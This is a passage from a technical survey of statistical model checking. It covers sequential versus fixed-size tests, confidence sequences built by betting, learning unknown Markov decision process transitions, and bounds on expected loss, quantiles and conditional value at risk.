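Reijsbergen and colleagues describe a remedy that Younes later proposed for unreliable verdicts near the threshold. It applies two sequential tests to the same runs, one comparing the threshold with the upper end of the indifference region and the other with the lower end. The combined procedure can return no verdict.

### Fixed or sequential?

Some researchers did not accept sequential testing. Hérault and colleagues preferred to know the number of runs in advance. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, considered deployed systems for which the analyst has a fixed set of recorded runs and can't get more. Their tool, VeStA, places p on the same side of the threshold as the observed rate and reports a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if p were exactly at the threshold. With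 a threshold of 0.001 and 1,000 recorded runs without a failure, it would place p below the threshold with a p-value of 37%. The conclusion therefore means little without the p-value, and as Sen and colleagues acknowledged, the method does not bound the error in advance.

They also reported that VeStA was faster than Younes's tool on two case studies. However, their timings excluded the generation of the runs and came from a faster processor, though they thought that using Java slowed VeStA by more than the processor sped it up. They agreed that a sequential test should in theory need fewer runs. In *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems* (2005), they gave a different reason for using fixed sample sizes, that many computers can then generate the runs in parallel.

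A sequential test can use runs simulated in parallel, but the analyst has to process the results in the order the runs started. If the simulator stops each run at its first failure, failing runs finish early, so processing results as they arrive would over-represent failures at first.

In later experiments, sequential tests needed fewer runs than fixed-size tests. With a threshold of 0.5, a half-width of 0.03 and error rates of 10%, the fixed-size plan of Kim and colleagues required 455 runs of the fuel controller, while the sequential test took 27 on average. Fixed-size tests remain the natural choice for recorded data, or when the number of runs must be set beforehand. An earlier survey had found VeStA, a fixed-size tool, less reliable than a sequential one, but Reijsbergen and colleagues saw no such difference when they programmed both tests themselves, so the problem was probably the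 software rather than the fixed size.

### Seven tests near the threshold

Reijsbergen and colleagues classified tests by what goes wrong when p is very close to the threshold. The sequential probability ratio test and its fixed-size counterpart may exceed their stated error rates. Tests based on confidence intervals may give no verdict because the threshold lies inside the interval. A third class stays within its stated error rate and always reaches a verdict eventually, but can take a very large number of runs.

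Tests in this last class, named after Azuma and after Darling and Robbins, track the number of failures minus the number expected at the threshold. They stop when this difference crosses a limit that widens as runs accumulate. The limit must grow faster than √n, because otherwise the difference would eventually cross it by chance alone. It must also grow more slowly than n, or the test might never detect a small gap between p and the threshold.

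The comparison used random draws with a known p in place of the simulator and repeated each test 1,000 times, with permitted error rates of 5% and a limit of 60 seconds for the sequential tests. Each test has a setting related to the gap between p and the threshold. For the first class, this is the half-width of the indifference region. For the interval tests, it is the smallest gap at which a verdict should be likely. For the last class, it is a guess at the gap and affects only speed. The table shows the hardest case, a threshold of 0.5 and a true p of 0.501, with the setting first equal to the gap and then 100 times the gap.

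| Test | Correct, setting 0.001 | Average runs | Correct, setting 0.1 | No verdict | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential probability ratio | 93.8% | 312,000 | 48.2% | 0% | 68 |
| Its fixed-size counterpart | 96.2% | 676,000 | 48.3% | 0% | 64 |
| Normal interval, fixed size | 95.0% | 2.6 million | 5.5% | 89.8% | 259 |
| Okamoto–Hoeffding interval | 99.4% | 6.0 million | 0.6% | 98.5% | 600 |
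| Normal interval, run until narrow | 93.4% | 2.6 million | 4.3% | 91.9% | 258 |
| Azuma | 100% | 3.8 million | 0% | 100% | 240 million |
| Darling–Robbins | 100% | 22 million | 100% | 0% | 27 million |

Wald's test needed the fewest runs when the region's width was set correctly. When it was not, the test's verdict after 68 runs was no more reliable than a coin toss, whereas the interval tests were mostly inconclusive. Narrowing the region as a precaution can require many more runs. Reducing the half-width from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplied the average number of runs by about 80 with p this close to the threshold, and by ten with p at 0.6.

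Reijsbergen and colleagues recommend no single test, because users differ in which weakness they can tolerate. Their experiments used thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, and several of the tests rely on normal approximations. They leave out exact binomial intervals, arguing that these differ from the approximate ones only when n is very small, but for rare failures the difference also appears at larger n.

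### The Bayesian test

A Bayesian sequential test starts from a prior, a distribution expressing how plausible each value of p is before any runs. In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, the analyst averages the probability of the observed results over the values of p separately on each side of the threshold, weighted by the prior. The ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor. Sampling stops when this factor exceeds a chosen number T or falls below 1/T. The test does not require an indifference region.

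The guarantee depends on the prior, and a Bayes factor of 100 does not mean 99% confidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and the prior is uniform, so every p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After 95 runs without a failure, the Bayes factor in favour of p < 0.001 passes 100 and the test approves the system. The factor is this large only because the prior probability of p < 0.001 was only 0.001, and the posterior probability that the system meets the threshold is just 9%. A system with a failure probability of 0.01, ten times the threshold, has a 38% chance of completing 95 runs without a failure.

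Stopping at a posterior probability of 99% is sounder, and takes about 4,600 failure-free runs with this prior. At most 1% of approvals would then be wrong on average, if the systems' failure probabilities follow the prior. But for a particular system with p just above the threshold, the error rate can be much higher.

### When a verdict is enough

A test is enough when the threshold is fixed beforehand and the decision has two outcomes, such as whether to release a controller. Accordingly, PRISM offers Wald's test only for properties that contain a threshold, and its interval methods are mainly for estimating the probability. Passing the test does not show how far p lies below the threshold, so comparing designs or combining risks requires an interval.

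A confidence interval can also be used to test a probability against a threshold. If the requirement is an upper bound on the failure probability, Budde and colleagues would answer yes when the whole interval lies at or below the threshold, no when the whole interval lies at or above it, and unknown otherwise. The runs from a sequential test can't be reused to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for this purpose, because their number was not fixed in advance.

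## Bounds that stay valid whenever sampling stops

Analysts often don't know in advance how many runs they will need, so they may simulate for a while, compute an interval, and simulate more if it is too wide. The confidence level of a Clopper–Pearson interval is not guaranteed under this procedure, because it holds only for a number of runs chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run and remains valid if the analyst stops at any time and for any reason, but its intervals are wider.

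### Why repeated checks break the guarantee

Computing a confidence interval repeatedly during sampling raises the chance that at least one interval misses p. Suppose an analyst computes a 95% interval after 100 runs and another after 200. Each misses p about 5% of the time, but they don't always miss together, so at least one misses in about 8% of repetitions if the counts roughly follow a bell curve. With five equally spaced checks, the chance rises to 14%, and with 100 checks, to 37%.

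Stopping at a chosen width also biases the result. For rare failures, a Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower when fewer runs have failed, so the analyst tends to stop when the count is unusually low. If a system's p is exactly the target u, extending a test that requires zero failures after one failure occurs raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Similar extensions after a second and a third failure raise it to 9.4% and 10.8%. If the analyst keeps extending the test after every failure, the system eventually passes with probability 1.

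This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average moves from its true value over an infinite series. The observed failure rate k/n keeps returning to a distance of about √(2p(1 − p) ln ln n / n) from p, on both sides. The half-width of a fixed-size interval shrinks like 1/√n, so the ratio of that distance to the half-width grows like √(ln ln n). This growth is very slow but has no limit, so eventually an interval misses p. Kueffner and colleagues prove a general version for every method whose interval always contains the observed rate and whose greatest width shrinks like 1/√n, including Clopper–Pearson and Okamoto–Hoeffding. If δ is small enough and p is one half, the chance that every interval in the series contains p is zero.

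Their counterexample has two steps. From the start, the system moves to a middle state with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. From the middle state it always reaches the goal, so the probability of reaching the goal is p. Both probabilities are unknown to the algorithm, which multiplies an interval for the first step by an interval for the second. Suppose it samples the second step so rarely that the second interval remains 0 to 1. The product then runs from 0 to U, the upper limit for the first step. The algorithm stops when the width of this product falls below ε. If ε equals p, it stops the first time U falls below p, which is also the first time the interval excludes the true value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, U eventually falls below p with probability 1, so the final interval is wrong with probability 1, whatever the stated confidence.

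The example is contrived, and Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which existing programs based on Okamoto–Hoeffding fail reliably. They attribute this to the looseness of the bound. At 95% confidence and p = 1/2, the deviations in the law outgrow the Okamoto–Hoeffding interval only when ln ln n exceeds ln 40, which happens beyond about 2 × 10^17 runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval is much tighter, and Frey had already shown that checking it repeatedly gives less than the stated confidence for some settings. If a programmer switches to this interval but keeps the old stopping rule, the flaw in the proof may therefore start to affect the results.

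Frey also proposed making each check stricter by exactly the amount that restores the overall confidence. According to Budde and colleagues, computing that amount becomes very hard at only 100 to 1,000 runs.

### From intervals to sequences

Let C_n be the interval after n runs. A fixed-size method guarantees that

for every n, P(C_n contains p) ≥ 1 − δ,

whereas a confidence sequence, an idea that Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, guarantees that

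P(for every n, C_n contains p) ≥ 1 − δ.

The second statement covers the whole series at once. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that it is equivalent to being correct with probability at least 1 − δ under every stopping rule. If all the intervals contain p, so does the one at which the analyst stops. Conversely, one possible rule is to stop at the first interval that misses p, so a method that is safe under every rule can produce such an interval with probability at most δ. The analyst may also intersect all the intervals so far, so the bounds never have to widen.

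The simplest construction uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several errors is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The analyst fixes a grid of sample sizes and divides δ among them. For example, the checks could come at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million runs and so on, with δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and half the previous share for each later one. With δ = 0.05 and no failures, the upper bounds at the first three checks are 3.7 × 10^-6, 2.2 × 10^-6 and 1.3 × 10^-6. If each sample size were instead the only one planned, the bounds would be 3.0, 1.5 and 0.75 × 10^-6. Between checks, the analyst has to use the bound from the most recent check.

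Both the grid and the division of δ affect how quickly the intervals shrink. If the analyst checks after every run and makes the i-th share of δ proportional to 1/i², the width shrinks like √(ln n / n). With the same shares on a grid of doubling sizes, it shrinks like √(ln ln n / n), because reaching n runs takes only about log n checks. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the share halves at each evenly spaced check, it falls so fast that the greatest width never shrinks to zero.

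### Betting against a candidate value

The union bound is looser than necessary because it ignores that successive checks share most of their runs. A test martingale avoids this problem. It records a gambler's wealth in a fair game, and the analyst plays one such game against each candidate value q for the failure probability.

The gambler starts with one unit. Before each run, the gambler makes a guess g at the failure probability, using only earlier runs. If the run fails, the wealth is multiplied by g/q, and otherwise by (1 − g)/(1 − q). If q is the true probability, the average multiplier is

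q × g/q + (1 − q) × (1 − g)/(1 − q) = g + (1 − g) = 1,

so no guessing strategy makes money on average. If q is wrong, sensible guesses make the wealth grow.

In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. The proof has the gambler stop playing as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. The game is fair, so the average wealth after n runs is still 1. Wealth is never negative, so this average is at least 1/δ times the probability of having reached 1/δ by then. That probability is therefore at most δ for every n. The Okamoto–Hoeffding proof applies the same reasoning, as Markov's inequality, at a single n. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville's inequality is usually quite tight in practice, with some slack because the wealth can jump past 1/δ.

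The confidence sequence consists of every q for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ, or 20 units at 95% confidence. It excludes the true p only if the gambler reaches that amount in the game for q = p. This is the only fair game, so the chance of that is at most δ. There is no need to divide δ among the candidates or the checks.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops this approach for any quantity between 0 and 1. Wald's sequential test is a special case in which p0 is the candidate and p1 is a fixed guess. A fixed guess is poor for estimation because the interval stops narrowing at a positive width. The gambler can instead adjust the guess as results arrive, or divide the initial unit among many guesses, which is called a mixture.

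A uniform mixture spreads it evenly over all values from 0 to 1. This is the same as guessing (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k failures in n runs, and the wealth has a simple formula. The analyst keeps q as long as

(n + 1) × C(n, k) q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) > δ.

*Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets* (2017) credits this rule to Robbins and the proof that it always gives an interval to Lai. The factor n + 1 appears because averaging over all failure probabilities makes each of the n + 1 possible counts equally likely (*Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, 2020).

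### How fast the intervals can shrink

No confidence sequence can shrink faster than √(ln ln n / n), because the observed rate keeps deviating from the true rate by that much. Intervals from uniform and other smooth mixtures shrink more slowly, as √(ln n / n), but stitching achieves the faster rate. It divides the runs into epochs, each longer than the last by a constant factor, applies Ville's inequality to a bet tuned to each epoch, and combines the resulting bounds with a union bound. Unlike a plain grid, stitching gives a valid interval after every run.

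At realistic sample sizes, constants affect the width of the bounds more than the faster rate does. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that ln ln n is only about 5.2 when n is 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. For a 95% confidence sequence on a probability, a stitched formula from Howard and colleagues gives a half-width of 0.0022 after a million runs. Their normal mixture, tuned to be tightest near 10,000 runs, gives 0.0018, and the fixed-size Okamoto–Hoeffding interval gives 0.0014. The stitched formula becomes narrower than this mixture only after more than a billion runs.

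*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that all these methods divide the same total error probability, so a bound that is tighter later must be looser earlier. Howard and colleagues recommend their stitched formula only when a simple closed form is essential. With a numerically computed mixture, they kept the width below twice that of a fixed-sample normal interval while the sample size grew 100,000-fold.

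For rare failures, adapting to the variance matters far more than the rate at which the bounds narrow. The widths just given allow for a variance as large as a fair coin's, so after 3 million runs without a failure, the stitched formula still gives an upper bound of about 1.3 × 10^-3. Betting methods improve the bounds most in this case, because the gambler can adapt the bets to data that vary little. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that their betting intervals were much narrower than earlier ones based on Hoeffding's inequality or on an estimated variance.

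### What free stopping costs

The table compares 95% upper bounds after 3 million runs. The fixed plan uses a Clopper–Pearson bound with all of δ on the upper side. The focused mixture uses a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10^6, which gives most weight to failure probabilities around one in a million.

| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-6 |
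| Focused mixture | 1.5 × 10^-6 | 2.2 × 10^-6 |
| Uniform mixture | 6.0 × 10^-6 | 7.0 × 10^-6 |

With no failures in n runs, the fixed plan gives the rule-of-three bound, ln(1/δ)/n, and the uniform mixture gives about [ln(1/δ) + ln(n + 1)]/n. At δ = 0.05 and n = 3 million, ln(1/δ) is 3.0 and ln(n + 1) is 14.9. The mixture would need 19.8 million failure-free runs to reach a bound of 10^-6, compared with about 3 million for the fixed plan.

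Most of this overhead comes from betting on the wrong values. In the game against q = 10^-5, a gambler who uses a uniform mixture stakes almost everything on much larger failure probabilities, so each failure-free run at first loses money. After 100,000 such runs the gambler has about 0.00003 units left, and reaching 20 units takes about 1.74 million failure-free runs in total.

The focused mixture is based on a better guess and loses far less. Its guarantee holds even if that guess is wrong, because the game against the true p is fair whatever the bets. If failures turn out to be common, the interval is still valid but much wider than the uniform mixture's. The analyst must choose the mixture before seeing any results.

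The failure-free test needs no correction. For a preset target u, let N be the number of failure-free runs it requires. Suppose an analyst checks after every run and may approve at any point from run N onwards if nothing has failed. The analyst can approve wrongly only if the first N runs contain no failure, which has probability at most δ when p is u or more. Later checks add no risk, because a failure in any run rules out approval from then on. *CITE* (2026) uses this argument to bound the probability of answers that have not yet appeared in repeated samples from a language model.

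In betting terms, the failure-free test amounts to guessing g = 0 every time. The wealth grows as fast as possible until the first failure, then stays at zero. The rule-of-three bound, 3.0/n, is therefore valid at every moment before the first failure, for all targets at once, but it can never improve after that failure. If the first failure comes after a million successful runs, the bound stays at 3.0 × 10^-6 even if the next billion runs all succeed.

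Before any run fails, a mixture gives a looser bound than the failure-free method because it also remains useful after a failure. The analyst can combine the two by assigning half of δ to the failure-free bound and half to a mixture. After 3 million runs without a failure, the combined bound is 1.2 × 10^-6, and if a run fails, the mixture's bound can still tighten.

### Learning unknown transition probabilities

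In the examples so far, the simulator uses a known model and the analyst needs only one number from each run. In other cases the transition probabilities are unknown, as they may be for a physical machine or a biological process. If the model is a Markov decision process, the analyst may also want the highest failure probability that any rule for choosing actions could produce. Sampling whole runs under one rule does not give this maximum, and there are usually far too many rules to test separately.

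The standard approach estimates the model piece by piece, in three repeated stages:

1. Sample some runs, and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. Turn the counts into confidence intervals for the transition probabilities.
3. Compute the lowest and highest values of the answer that are consistent with all the intervals, and return to stage 1 if they are too far apart.

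The third stage works backwards from the failure states. Suppose an action leads either to safety or to a state whose failure probability is at most 0.2. If the upper limit on the chance of entering that state is 0.03, the action's failure probability is at most 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006. The algorithm takes the worst action in each state and repeats the calculation across the model until the bounds converge. The final bounds are valid whenever all the intervals are.

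Because the analyst returns to stage 1 until the answer looks precise enough, the intervals need to stay valid under repeated checks. Kueffner and colleagues list six earlier works that reuse the whole of δ at every repetition, which invalidates their proofs. One of them, *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), divides δ among all the transitions but not among the repetitions. The exception they found was *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), which halves the share of δ at each repetition, although a bug in the original program kept it from dividing the confidence properly.

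Kueffner and colleagues divide δ among every combination of state and action, then run a separate confidence sequence for each. With 10,000 combinations and δ = 0.05, each receives 5 × 10^-6. This raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 12.2, so each combination needs only roughly four times as many samples. The bounds are valid after every sample, so the algorithm can update them continuously and direct further sampling to the actions that currently look most likely to reach the target.

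The new method, ValueTest, makes a single bet against the whole distribution over next states. It then finds the lowest and highest average failure probability among the distributions that the bet has not ruled out. This avoids dividing δ again among the individual transitions, which helps most when an action has many possible outcomes.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. A weaker assumption is that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability, p_min. The algorithm then uses part of δ to establish that it has seen every transition. Once the lower limits for the observed transitions from a state add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too small for another transition. Without either assumption, no finite number of samples can bound the long-run failure probability,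 because a single unseen transition, however improbable, can change it from 0 to 1 if the system passes through that transition's starting state often enough.

The same betting tests can monitor a system in operation. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) checks whether a real process still fits a model that gives each transition probability as a range. In one example, the model gives the chance of moving right as between 0.65 and 0.85, but the true chance is above this range for both available actions.

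### The 2026 comparison

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard models from the PRISM benchmark suite and a community collection. The models had 62 to 345,120 states and included network protocols and a version of Pac-Man. They ran each experiment ten times, with a limit of 120 seconds per run, and mainly measured how many samples each method needed to reach a set precision. As a baseline, they reimplemented the 2019 algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, fixing the bug and adding some later improvements.

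For each model, a method's sample count was divided by that of the best method, and the method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios. A method that was the best on every model would score 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| Uniform mixture | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson at periodic checks, gradual division of δ | 5.9 |
| Okamoto–Hoeffding at periodic checks, δ halved each time | 22 |
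| Reprogrammed 2019 algorithm | 50 |

The reported average of 50 times fewer samples compares the baseline with the best method for each model. For ValueTest alone, the ratio is about 38. Some of the gain comes from batch size rather than confidence sequences, because the baseline's batches start at 100,000 runs and those of the other periodic methods start at 100. ValueTest needs about 4.5 times fewer samples than the best of those other periodic methods. One confidence sequence, based on betting with Hoeffding's inequality, scored 11, which is worse than several methods that check only periodically.

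In a separate test on single distributions, each method received 100,000 samples. Even though ValueTest allows sampling to stop at any time, it was sometimes more precise than Clopper–Pearson intervals that used all of δ at one moment, because it bounds the average directly instead of combining separate bounds on the average's parts.

The precision targets in the main comparison ranged from 0.05 to 0.9. An algorithm can reach them without distinguishing a failure probability of one in a million from one in a hundred, so the large savings may not carry over to rare failures.

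## Bounding expected and extreme losses

The methods so far reduce each run to a 1 or a 0. But an accident that kills ten people and one that kills ten thousand both count as failures, so analysts often have the simulator return a loss for each run, such as deaths, dollars or hours of outage. The expected loss is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. (Model-checking papers usually call it the expected reward, even when the quantity is bad.) No number of runs is enough to put an upper bound on the expected loss unless the analyst knows the largest loss a run can produce or makes some assumption that replaces that maximum.

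### Why the bound needs a maximum

A very improbable loss can make up most of the expected loss if it is large enough. A loss of 10^15 that occurs in one run in a billion adds a million to the expected loss, but has a 99.7% chance of never occurring in 3 million simulated runs.

Budde and colleagues use this construction to show that the obstacle is general to statistics. Suppose a method gives a 95% upper bound that is valid for every distribution of losses. Now suppose any model is altered so that, with probability τ, a run suffers an extra loss of v/τ. The expected loss is now at least v. If τ is far smaller than 1/n, then n runs will almost certainly include none of these extra losses, and the results will look exactly like those from the original model. So if the method gave a bound below v more than 5% of the time on the original model, then for small enough τ it would also do so on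 the altered model. Such a bound is wrong there, which contradicts the 95% guarantee. Since this holds for every v, the method can give a finite bound at most 5% of the time on any model.

The textbook normal interval always gives a finite bound, so it can't be valid in general. Budde and colleagues tested it on a chain whose expected value of 1 comes from an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value about 39% of the time, which is the chance that 500 runs include the rare outcome. When they don't, the interval shrinks to a single point, as the Wald interval does when no run fails.

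The interval does better on ordinary models. Its coverage was significantly below 95% in 10 of 44 benchmark cases with 1,000 runs each, and the lowest coverage was 90.8%. Coverage fell as low as 72% when the interval was recomputed after every run and sampling stopped once it was narrow enough.

Five of the tools in their survey gave intervals for expected losses from a fixed number of runs. Only COSMOS and Plasma Lab used a sound method, and only where the maximum loss was obvious. Otherwise, COSMOS used an interval based on a normal approximation, and Plasma Lab reported an estimate with no error bounds.

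### Hoeffding's inequality for losses

Suppose every loss lies between 0 and a known maximum b. The Chernoff argument used for probabilities needs one more step here, a limit on the mean of e^(tX), where X is the loss from one run. The exponential curve bends upwards, so between 0 and b it lies below the straight line joining its two ends. Among all losses with a given mean, the mean of e^(tX) is therefore largest when every run loses either 0 or b. That is the coin-tossing case again, multiplied by b, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

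expected loss ≤ average observed loss + b √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

A two-sided interval uses ln(2/δ) instead, and a precision of ε requires (b/ε)² ln(2/δ)/2 runs. If b is 1,000 and ε is 1, that is 1.8 million runs at 95% confidence. Doubling b quadruples the number of runs, even if no run comes near the maximum.

### A band around the whole distribution

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the probabilities of all sizes of loss at once. Let F(x) be the probability that a run loses at most x, and let G(x) be the share of the n runs that did. With probability at least 1 − δ,

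|G(x) − F(x)| ≤ Δ for every x, where Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For one threshold x chosen in advance, this is the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound. The DKW inequality gives the same margin for all thresholds at once. G is a step function that rises from 0 to 1, and the true curve F lies within a band that extends Δ above and below it.

To bound the mean, the analyst finds the best and worst distributions that fit inside the band. The analyst gets the worst by raising the smallest losses, a share Δ of the runs, to b, and the best by lowering the largest losses, also a share Δ of the runs, to 0. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, credit this method to a 1969 paper by Anderson.

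For example, suppose b is 100 and, out of 1,000 runs, 900 lose nothing, 80 lose 10 and 20 lose 50. The average loss is 1.8, and Δ at 95% confidence is 0.043, which corresponds to about 43 runs. Raising 43 losses from 0 to 100 increases the average to 6.1. Lowering the 43 largest losses to 0 removes all the losses of 50 and about 23 of the losses of 10, which reduces the average to 0.57. The DKW interval is therefore 0.57 to 6.1, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives −2.5 to 6.1.

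The DKW interval is never wider than Hoeffding's. The analyst alters a share Δ of the losses, each by at most b, so the average moves by at most Δb in either direction, which is Hoeffding's margin. The DKW interval can be as little as half as wide, when every run has the same loss. With 500,000 runs on each of their 44 cases, Budde and colleagues found that Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW intervals. They recommend DKW whenever the number of runs is fixed.

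But most of this improvement was at the lower end. The upper ends stayed close to Hoeffding's, as in the example, because the smallest losses were far below the maximum. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) shows that the upper margin is at most Δ times the distance from the smallest observed loss to b. When most runs lose nothing, that distance is the whole range.

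For rare catastrophes, other methods give far lower upper bounds. Suppose an accident can cost up to 1 billion dollars, and 3 million runs produce no loss. At 95% confidence, one-sided versions of Hoeffding and DKW both give an upper bound of about 707,000 dollars on the expected loss. A bound by Maurer and Pontil, which uses the observed variance, gives about 2,900 dollars. Phan and colleagues say this bound is usually looser than Anderson's unless the variance is tiny compared with the range and there are many runs, but simulations of rare catastrophes often meet both conditions.

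The rule of three does better still. It puts the probability of any loss below one in a million, so the expected loss is below 1,000 dollars. To allow for routine small losses, the analyst can choose a threshold c beforehand and use the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of exceeding it:

expected loss ≤ c + (b − c) × P(loss > c).

### Finding a maximum in the model

The value of b often follows from the model itself. If no state incurs a loss greater than r, the loss at a particular moment is at most r, and the total over t steps is at most (t + 1)r, counting the initial state. A tool can usually read r from the model's description without exploring its states. If later losses are discounted by a constant factor g per step, the total is at most r/(1 − g) even without a time limit. These maximums are valid but can be very loose, since few runs incur the highest loss at every step.

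An undiscounted total loss with no time limit may have no maximum. Suppose a process loses 1 at each step and then stops with probability 1/2. Its expected loss is 2, but its actual loss can be any whole number from 1 upwards.

Budde and colleagues prove that a cut-off still exists for any finite chain that eventually reaches its end state. Suppose the chain has m states, and each possible transition has probability at least p_min. From any state, some path leads to the end within m steps with probability at least p_min^m, so a run lasts longer than qm steps with probability at most (1 − p_min^m)^q. The possible loss grows only in proportion to q while this probability shrinks exponentially, so for large enough q, runs longer than this contribute less than ε to the expected loss. The analyst can ignore them, add ε to the bound, and use the maximum loss up to the cut-off as b.

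The cut-off is far too large to use. For a chain with five states, a minimum transition probability of 0.05, a loss of at most 1 per state and ε = 1, Budde and colleagues put it at over 10^8 episodes. A tighter formula in their appendix gives about 6 × 10^7. With the first cut-off, the maximum loss is about 5 × 10^8, and Hoeffding's inequality would need about 5 × 10^17 runs for a precision of 1. In the proof, they have to assume that every episode depends on the least likely path, which has a probability of one in 3.2 million. A better cut-off would require knowing the chain's transitions, and statistical model checking is meant to work without that knowledge.

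### Lower bounds on harm

A lower bound on the mean loss can be computed without a known maximum, provided losses are never negative. Replacing the largest share Δ of the losses with 0 and averaging gives a valid lower bound that approaches the true mean as the number of runs, n, grows. MODES, the simulator that Budde and colleagues extended, now computes this bound by default for totals with no time limit. Across their benchmarks, ten times as many runs reduced the gap between the bound and the true value by a factor of about 2.6.

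This method works because it uses the whole sample, not just its average. In *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, Phan and Learned-Miller (2026) derive the best possible lower bound on expected loss that depends only on the average, when losses have no maximum. At 95% confidence, this bound is about 5% of the observed average, and more runs don't improve it, because a system with such a low expected loss could produce the observed average 5% of the time through a single loss as large as the observed total.

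A lower bound on expected loss is less useful for a safety decision than an upper bound. It can justify rejecting a design if it is high, but it can't justify approving one, because the true expected loss may be far higher. The method also discards the largest losses, which matter most here. A catastrophe with a probability of one in a million doesn't affect the lower bound until Δ is below 10^-6, which takes 1.8 × 10^12 runs. Lower bounds are more useful for quantities that should be large, such as the average time until a system first fails.

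### Quantiles

A quantile describes how large losses get without averaging them. The t-quantile is the smallest value v such that a run loses at most v with probability at least t. If the 0.99-quantile is 50, a run loses more than 50 with probability at most 0.01.

Bounding a quantile doesn't require a known maximum loss, because the size of the losses beyond the quantile doesn't affect it. The simplest upper bound is the largest loss in the sample. It falls below the t-quantile only if the losses in all n runs do, which has probability at most t^n, so the bound is valid at confidence 1 − δ once t^n ≤ δ. For the 0.95-quantile at 95% confidence, this takes 59 runs. According to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), the German nuclear safety institute introduced this method, named after Wilks, to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

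The bound from 59 runs tends to be high. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) reports a result of 2.313 for a quantile whose true value was 1.645. Even a tight bound on the 0.95-quantile does not limit the worst 5% of outcomes. Covering all but one outcome in a million takes 3 million runs, as with the rule of three.

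The DKW band bounds every quantile at once. An upper bound on the t-quantile is the smallest loss at which G reaches t + Δ, and a lower bound is the smallest at which it reaches t − Δ. If t + Δ is more than 1, the band gives no upper bound except the known maximum.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues added this method to MODES and pointed out a limitation in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025). Suppose a loss is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its 0.5-quantile is 1. A sound upper bound on it will usually stay at 2 however many runs the analyst does, because the data can never rule out that the probability of a loss of 1 is slightly below one half.

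### Conditional value at risk

Two systems can have the same 0.99-quantile even if the worst 1% of runs lose 100 in one and 10 million in the other. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst share *a* of outcomes, distinguishes them. In the sample of 1,000 runs above, the worst 5% are the 20 runs that lost 50 and 30 of those that lost 10, so the estimated CVaR is (20 × 50 + 30 × 10)/50 = 26.

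The upper bound again comes from raising the smallest share Δ of the losses to b, which here sets the losses of 43 runs to 100. The worst 50 runs are now those 43 and seven that lost 50, with a mean loss of 93. The table gives bounds from the same band for several quantities, along with the bounds from 100,000 runs that lost 0, 10 and 50 in the same proportions.

| Quantity | Estimate | 1,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
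|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.8 | 0.57 to 6.1 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| 0.95-quantile | 10 | 10 to 50 | 10 to 10 |
| 0.99-quantile | 50 | 10 to 100 | 50 to 50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 26 | 10 to 93 | 23 to 34 |

All the bounds in a column hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, because they are all correct whenever the band contains F. The number of runs must be fixed in advance, as with other intervals for a fixed sample size.

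The 2025 paper by Budde and colleagues also gives CVaR bounds, but for the average of the lowest share of outcomes. In a model with 17 billion states that counts the draws needed to collect a set of coupons, 1,000 runs bounded the mean of the lowest 30% between 7.28 and 9.21, but gave only a lower bound, 11.82, for the overall mean. An upper bound on the mean of the lowest outcomes doesn't require a known maximum. These are the bad outcomes when the quantity is a profit. When it is a loss, the bad outcomes are the highest, and an upper bound on their mean does require a known maximum.

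Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, study the highest outcomes. They also show how to use runs of a cheaper model in place of the real one. If the cheap model's probability of staying at or below any given loss is never more than ε too high, and no loss in either model exceeds b, then

The CVaR of the real model at share a is at most (ε/a) b + (1 − ε/a) × (CVaR of the cheap model at share a − ε).

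When ε reaches a, the bound is b. A low-compute model with an error of one percentage point therefore gives no information about the worst 1% of outcomes.

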